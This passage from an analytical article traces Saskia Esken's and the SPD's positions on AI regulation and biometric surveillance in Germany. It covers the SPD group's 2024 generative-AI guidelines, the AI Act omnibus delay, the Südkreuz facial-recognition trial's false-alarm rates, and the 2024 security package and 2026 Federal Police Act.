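The group's June statement makes the praise for the compromise more credible, because Marvi had preferred binding rules before his government opposed them. The German government took longer to support the compromise and settled its internal differences only at the end of January 2024, days before the member states' ambassadors endorsed the text.

### The group's own rules for using AI

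On 26 June 2024 the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion issued guidelines for its members and staff on using generative AI in parliamentary work, *Leitlinien zur Nutzung von generativer KI in der parlamentarischen Arbeit* (2024). Most of the AI Act's duties would not apply for about two years, and the group wanted rules for the meantime. It endorsed the Act's risk-based approach and saw good uses for generative AI in organising work, drafting, transcribing and translating.

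The group advised members and staff not to type personal or confidential information into public chatbots, because many suppliers use such entries for further training. It said they should use AI for texts that do not depend on facts, or on subjects they know well enough to spot mistakes. It also told them to look out for stereotypes, which it traced to the training data, and noted that about 82 percent of the data for GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, came from collections of internet content. Esken had made the same general point about data in 2018, but it was commonplace by 2024.

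The guidelines also contain political demands that go further than the May 2023 paper:

- On copyright, the group wanted suppliers to disclose which protected works they use and to give authors and performers a fair share of the income. It described the use of works without consent or payment as a threat to creative people's livelihoods.
- On disinformation, it supported labels for AI content but conceded that people with bad intentions would ignore the rule and that watermarks can be removed. It therefore also wanted to teach the public more about AI and the media.
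- On work, it objected to the treatment of people in Kenya who had sorted violent and disturbing texts for OpenAI for no more than two dollars an hour, and called for decent pay along the whole supply chain.

The group also warned about electricity and water use. It cited an estimate that training GPT-3 took 1,300 megawatt-hours of electricity, about as much as 650 single-person households in Germany use in a year.

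Esken belonged to the group, so the guidelines were meant for her office too. They do not name her as an author.

### Changes to the rules since 2024

In December 2023, Marvi and Zorn asked for one strong German authority to supervise the Act, so that responsibility would not be scattered. Germany missed the EU's deadline of 2 August 2025 for naming its national authorities. The traffic-light coalition had collapsed before passing the necessary law. In early 2026, the cabinet of Friedrich Merz, in which the SPD is the junior partner, approved a bill that gives the main role to the Federal Network Agency. Other authorities keep some areas, such as finance, so the bill only partly meets the two rapporteurs' request.

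Meanwhile, on 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the Act as part of the "digital omnibus", a package of changes to several EU digital laws. The proposal would postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems because the technical standards that tell companies how to meet them were late. Duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring would start by 2 December 2027 at the latest, instead of on 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, would start by 2 August 2028 at the latest. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council agreed on these dates in May 2026.

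Supporters of the delay argue that companies cannot prepare for requirements nobody has spelled out yet. But the delay means that people such as rejected loan applicants must wait another 16 months for the Act's protection and rely on data protection law until then.

The Bundestag debated AI regulation again on 25 September 2026, at the Greens' request. Speakers from several parties thanked them for it, according to the Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026). The debate was about whether developers in Germany have enough freedom and whether the state is keeping its promise to protect people. Esken has made no known statement on the omnibus or the German bill.

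## Biometric surveillance, from the 2020 railway station plan to the 2026 police law

Esken had led the SPD for four weeks when *Der Spiegel* reported on 3 January 2020 that the interior minister, Horst Seehofer, wanted automatic facial recognition at 134 railway stations and 14 airports. Seehofer belonged to the CSU, one of the SPD's coalition partners. His ministry did not confirm the plan, according to a Euractiv report on the Greek news site Protothema. A government spokesman said only that an amendment to the Federal Police Act would give the police "improved technical possibilities". The Federal Police are responsible for security at stations and airports.

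### Esken's objection and the end of the plan

Esken responded on Twitter the next day. Biometric Update's *Face biometrics deployed for train station security in Asia* reports, without quoting her post, that she was concerned about false positives, where the software mistakes a passer-by for a wanted person. The article also mentions that one study found such errors were more common for people with dark skin, and that people can evade the cameras by turning their heads, but it does not attribute these points to her.

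Her reported objection is practical and doesn't establish whether she would have accepted a system that made no mistakes. Viktor Schlüter, who founded the initiative Digitale Freiheit (Digital Freedom), told Euractiv that he would reject even a perfect system because people who feel watched begin to restrict themselves. Ulrich Kelber, the federal data protection commissioner and a former SPD member of the Bundestag, warned that people might stay away from demonstrations. Meyer (2020) reports in *Privacy, bias and safety* that Kelber also said there was no legal basis for the technology.

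Seehofer dropped the passage from his draft that month. The FDP's *Mehr Überwachung führt nicht zu mehr Sicherheit* (2020) welcomed the decision on 24 January. The ministry told Meyer that it still considered facial recognition very useful but wanted to be sure citizens accepted it before passing a law. The SPD was in the government and could have blocked the bill, but there is no known evidence that Esken's post or her party caused the withdrawal.

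Seehofer had not clearly given up the technology either. Monroy reported in *German authorities improve face recognition* that the ministry thought existing law already allowed automatic analysis of camera images, because it let the Federal Police use "automatic" recording devices. Legal scholars disagreed about this. In a Bundestag motion that spring, the FDP argued that analysing images needs its own legal basis because it intrudes on people's rights more than recording does (FDP 2020).

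### How many false alarms?

The Federal Police had tested facial recognition at Berlin's Südkreuz station from August 2017 to July 2018. Volunteers (312 in the first phase) gave the police their photographs and carried transponders that showed when they were at the station. Systems from three manufacturers searched for their faces among everyone who passed the test cameras. The police used good photographs for the first six months and poorer ones from the station's cameras for the next six.

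The Bundesregierung's *Ergebnisse des Pilotprojekts zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz* (2018) is the government's reply to questions from the Left party. It says that about 106,000 people passed through the station each day, and that the test cameras filmed about 26,000 of them. The Left's questions quote the hit and error rates from the police report. Multiplying the error rates by 26,000 gives the number of false alarms to expect:

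| When the system raises an alarm | Volunteers recognised | False-match rate | False alarms among 26,000 people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First phase, combined system | 76.7% | 0.67% | About 174 a day |
| Second phase, any of the three systems reports a match | Over 80% | 0.34% | About 88 a day |
| Second phase, all three systems report the same match | About two thirds | 0.00018% | About one in three weeks |

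If cameras had filmed all 106,000 passengers, the 0.34 percent rate would have produced about 360 false alarms a day.

The police report used the example of 600 "Gefährder" at large, people the police consider capable of a politically motivated attack. If they passed the test cameras as often as the average resident of Germany, one of them would appear about every five days, given 26,000 people filmed a day in a country of 83 million. A system that recognises 80 percent of them would then raise a genuine alarm about once a week, after nearly 600 false ones. Some of the 600 may live near the station, but even if they used it twenty times as often as other people, there would still be about 30 false alarms for each genuine one. False alarms would outnumber genuine ones despite an error rate of only 0.34 percent because almost everyone the cameras film is innocent.

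This supports Esken's concern, at least for a system that raises an alarm whenever any one of the three programs finds a match. The strongest counterargument is the last row of the table, where all three programs must agree. Genuine alarms would then outnumber false ones on the same assumptions, but the police would miss about a third of the wanted people.

A real system might not do so well. In the second phase, the system only had to match faces with pictures taken by the same station's cameras. The volunteers knew about the test and may have looked towards the cameras more than other travellers would. A longer list of wanted people creates more chances for a false match. The government replied that other stations had similar cameras and it saw no reason to expect different results in normal use.

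### The case the police made

The interior ministry gave more favourable figures than those in the table. It claimed an average hit rate of 80 percent and one false match per 1,000 people, according to the broadcaster DW. That false match rate would still mean 26 false alarms a day among the people filmed at Südkreuz. Dieter Romann, head of the Federal Police, said the technology would make it easier to find criminals without special police operations.

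The government added that the software would only alert officers, who would compare the two pictures and decide what to do. If they spotted an error, the passer-by would notice nothing. It pointed out that the police sometimes mistake one person for another even without software, and that an officer's attention to a video screen fades after 20 minutes. After a terrorist attack, or just before one, the police might reasonably accept many false alarms to find a suspect quickly.

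This last argument is strong for a short search for one person. It's weaker for permanent surveillance at 134 stations, where officers would have to check alarms every day and might come to assume each one is false. The government admitted that the trial did not test how well officers spot mistakes. It also gave no separate results for people with darker skin, although the Left had asked about them.

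No federal authority, including the Federal Police, could inspect the algorithms, because the manufacturers treated them as trade secrets. Esken had criticised the same kind of secrecy at the Schufa in 2018, and demanded maximum transparency when the state itself uses algorithms to make decisions.

### The 2021 coalition agreement

The traffic-light coalition's agreement of November 2021 went further than Esken's reported objection, because it opposed biometric surveillance regardless of how often the software makes mistakes. In one clause, the parties reject the use of biometric data collection for surveillance and promise to protect anonymity in public places and on the internet. In another, they say that EU law should rule out "biometrische Erkennung im öffentlichen Raum" (biometric recognition in public spaces). *Haltung zeigen*, a letter to members of the Bundestag from the Humanistische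 Union, a civil liberties group, later cited both clauses in criticising the coalition.

Esken helped negotiate the agreement and signed it as party co-leader, which publicly committed her to both clauses and is good evidence that she accepted them. It is not known who proposed them. The FDP had already demanded in January 2020 that Germany should not use facial recognition, and specialist working groups drafted much of the agreement, so her signature is weak evidence that she was behind the clauses.

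The coalition could keep the first promise by itself, by not giving German authorities new powers, but it needed other EU countries and the European Parliament to achieve the second aim.

### What the AI Act bans and what it allows

The AI Act's ban on live remote biometric identification by the police has exceptions for three purposes:

- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
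- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in certain serious crimes, such as murder, rape and drug trafficking, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, the police can start first and apply within 24 hours, but they must stop and delete the data if permission is refused. They must also assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system.

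If the police believe a kidnapped child is on the way to a station, a judge could allow them to compare every face there with the child's photograph, for a limited time and in a limited area. The Act would not let them leave the cameras running for months to look for anyone with an outstanding fine.

A country has to pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions, and it can allow fewer uses than the Act does, or none. Germany could therefore have kept a complete ban on live identification by police by passing no law. EFF, an American digital rights organisation, noted that German civil society groups had hoped for a national ban because of the coalition agreement.

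The rules for retrospective identification are looser. To search recordings for a particular suspect, the police must apply for approval within 48 hours, but they do not need approval to identify a potential suspect for the first time from verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. Every search must be connected to a crime or a missing person. The EU's postponement of the high-risk rules to December 2027 also covers these duties.

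The AI Act also bans AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or surveillance cameras. The ban became important in Germany in 2024.

The AI Act fell well short of the coalition's aim because it sets conditions for biometric recognition in public places instead of ruling it out. In a later Bundestag motion on behalf of the Left party, *Für öffentliche Räume ohne automatisierte biometrische Erkennungssysteme*, Vogtschmidt, Bünger and colleagues criticised these gaps. The SPD group had also regretted the incomplete ban on live identification.

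### Faeser's plan and the security package of 2024

Less than two weeks after the AI Act came into force, Interior Minister Nancy Faeser (SPD) drew criticism from her own side for a plan to let the police use facial recognition to compare pictures of suspects with photographs on the internet. The police could, for example, use a screenshot from a video of an attack to search social media for the attacker's name or whereabouts, according to Biometric Update's *Draft bill allowing German police to search web with facial recognition panned*.

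On 12 August 2024, D64 (2024), a digital policy association close to the SPD, condemned the plan as total surveillance of public space. Its co-chair Erik Tuchtfeld argued that the police would search the background of every holiday photo on social media, turning people's phones into surveillance cameras for the state.

Eleven days later, a man killed three people with a knife at a festival in Solingen. The government then put the face searches into a security package, together with new rules on asylum and knives. Faeser's idea predated the attack, so the attack better explains the speed of the legislation than the origin of the idea.

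Two days after the attack, Esken discussed it on Caren Miosga's television talk show. She said there was not much to learn from this case, because the attacker had apparently been unknown to the police and so could not have been under observation. Many people criticised the remark. Her point would also apply to any system that looks for people on a police list, because the attacker would not have been on it, though she was not talking about facial recognition. It does not apply in the same way to Faeser's proposal, which was meant partly to identify people whose names the police do not know.

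EFF thought the package contradicted the coalition agreement and broke the AI Act's ban on building face databases. The package's supporters could say that it dealt with suspects' pictures on the internet after a crime, not with cameras that identify everyone at a station. That is a fair reading of the agreement's clause on EU law, but it is harder to reconcile with the other clause, which rejected biometric surveillance and promised anonymity on the internet too.

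The second criticism depends on how such a search works. Because software cannot search the whole internet each time the police have a new suspect, somebody first has to collect a huge number of pictures, convert each face into a set of numbers and store the results. The police can then compare the suspect's face with these. A government could try to stay within the law by searching only selected websites or a small number of pictures, but the search would then find fewer people.

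Some members of the SPD and Green parliamentary groups objected to the package. Tuchtfeld accused the coalition of "blind actionism" and of trying to outdo the conservatives on security, according to heise online's *Facial recognition*. The coalition narrowed the face searches before the Bundestag passed the package on 18 October 2024. On the same day the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, refused consent to the bill containing the new police powers. The other bill became law. It lets the migration office compare photographs of asylum seekers who have no papers with pictures on the internet.

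Esken made no known statement on the face searches, and none of the accounts cited here records how she voted. A vote for the package would be weak evidence of her view of the searches, because the package covered many other subjects and came from a government led by her own party.

### The 2026 bills and the Federal Police Act

Friedrich Merz's government of CDU/CSU and SPD revived the idea in 2026. Interior minister Alexander Dobrindt (CSU) and justice minister Stefanie Hubig (SPD) agreed on three bills, according to the newspaper junge Welt. The bills would let authorities compare faces with online pictures and videos, automatically analyse large amounts of police data, and use existing data on people to train surveillance software, as Civic Space Watch's *GERMANY* explains.

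The internet industry association eco called the face searches a "blueprint for digital mass surveillance", according to Biometric Update's *Germany moves to allow police facial recognition searches of online images*. Köver (2026) reported in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig* that experts at a Bundestag hearing on 21 September called the bills unconstitutional.

Live facial recognition was part of a different bill, a reform of the Federal Police Act. The CDU/CSU and SPD groups added it to the government's draft by amendment in July, according to *Bundespolizei soll biometrische Gesichtserkennung erhalten* (2026). In January 2023, the SPD group had called for a ban on biometric recognition in public places.

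The law permits live recognition at stations and other places the Federal Police are responsible for, for instance to avert an urgent danger to life or to find certain missing people. The police generally need a judge's order, according to *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes*, a summary by the vote-tracking website abgeordnetenwatch. The Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026) reported that supporters gave the example of a kidnapped child during the debate.

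The same law lets the police use AI to detect movements that suggest a crime or an emergency, such as someone drawing a knife or falling onto the tracks. The software does not need to identify the person to do this.

The 2026 law is much narrower than the permanent surveillance reported in 2020, so Esken's concern about false alarms applies less to it. The Südkreuz systems compared each passer-by with a few hundred faces. If false matches are roughly proportional to the number of faces searched for, scaling the 0.34 percent rate down to a search for one child would give less than one false alarm a day among 26,000 people. Officers could easily check that many, and most people would think the effort worthwhile.

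The objection that the cameras also scan everyone else remains. An employee of Saxony's data protection commissioner argued that live face comparison violates the constitution, based on the Federal Constitutional Court's decisions on automatic number plate checks, according to heise online's *Bavaria's interior minister calls for surveillance with live facial recognition*. The court ruled in 2018 that such checks interfere with the rights even of drivers whose plates produce no match. But it did not forbid them altogether, so a narrow law on live face comparison might survive too.

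The Bundestag approved the reform with the coalition's votes on 10 July 2026, as taz's *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026) reported. Members voted by standing up, so there is no record of how Esken or anyone else voted. The law needed at least 316 votes, a majority of all members, and nobody had established whether it received them. The Bundestag therefore repeated the final vote on 25 September, by roll call and without debate, as Hausding's *Schlussabstimmung über die Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026) announced. This time 322 members voted yes, 134 voted no, 118 abstained and 56 did not take part. The Bundesrat also approved the law.

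According to abgeordnetenwatch, the no votes came from the Greens, the Left and three members of the far-right AfD, so Esken did not vote against the law. The coalition parties won 328 seats in 2025, so if all 322 yes votes came from their members, only about six of them abstained or were absent. Esken probably voted yes, but the totals don't prove it. She has made no known public comment on the law or its facial recognition clause.
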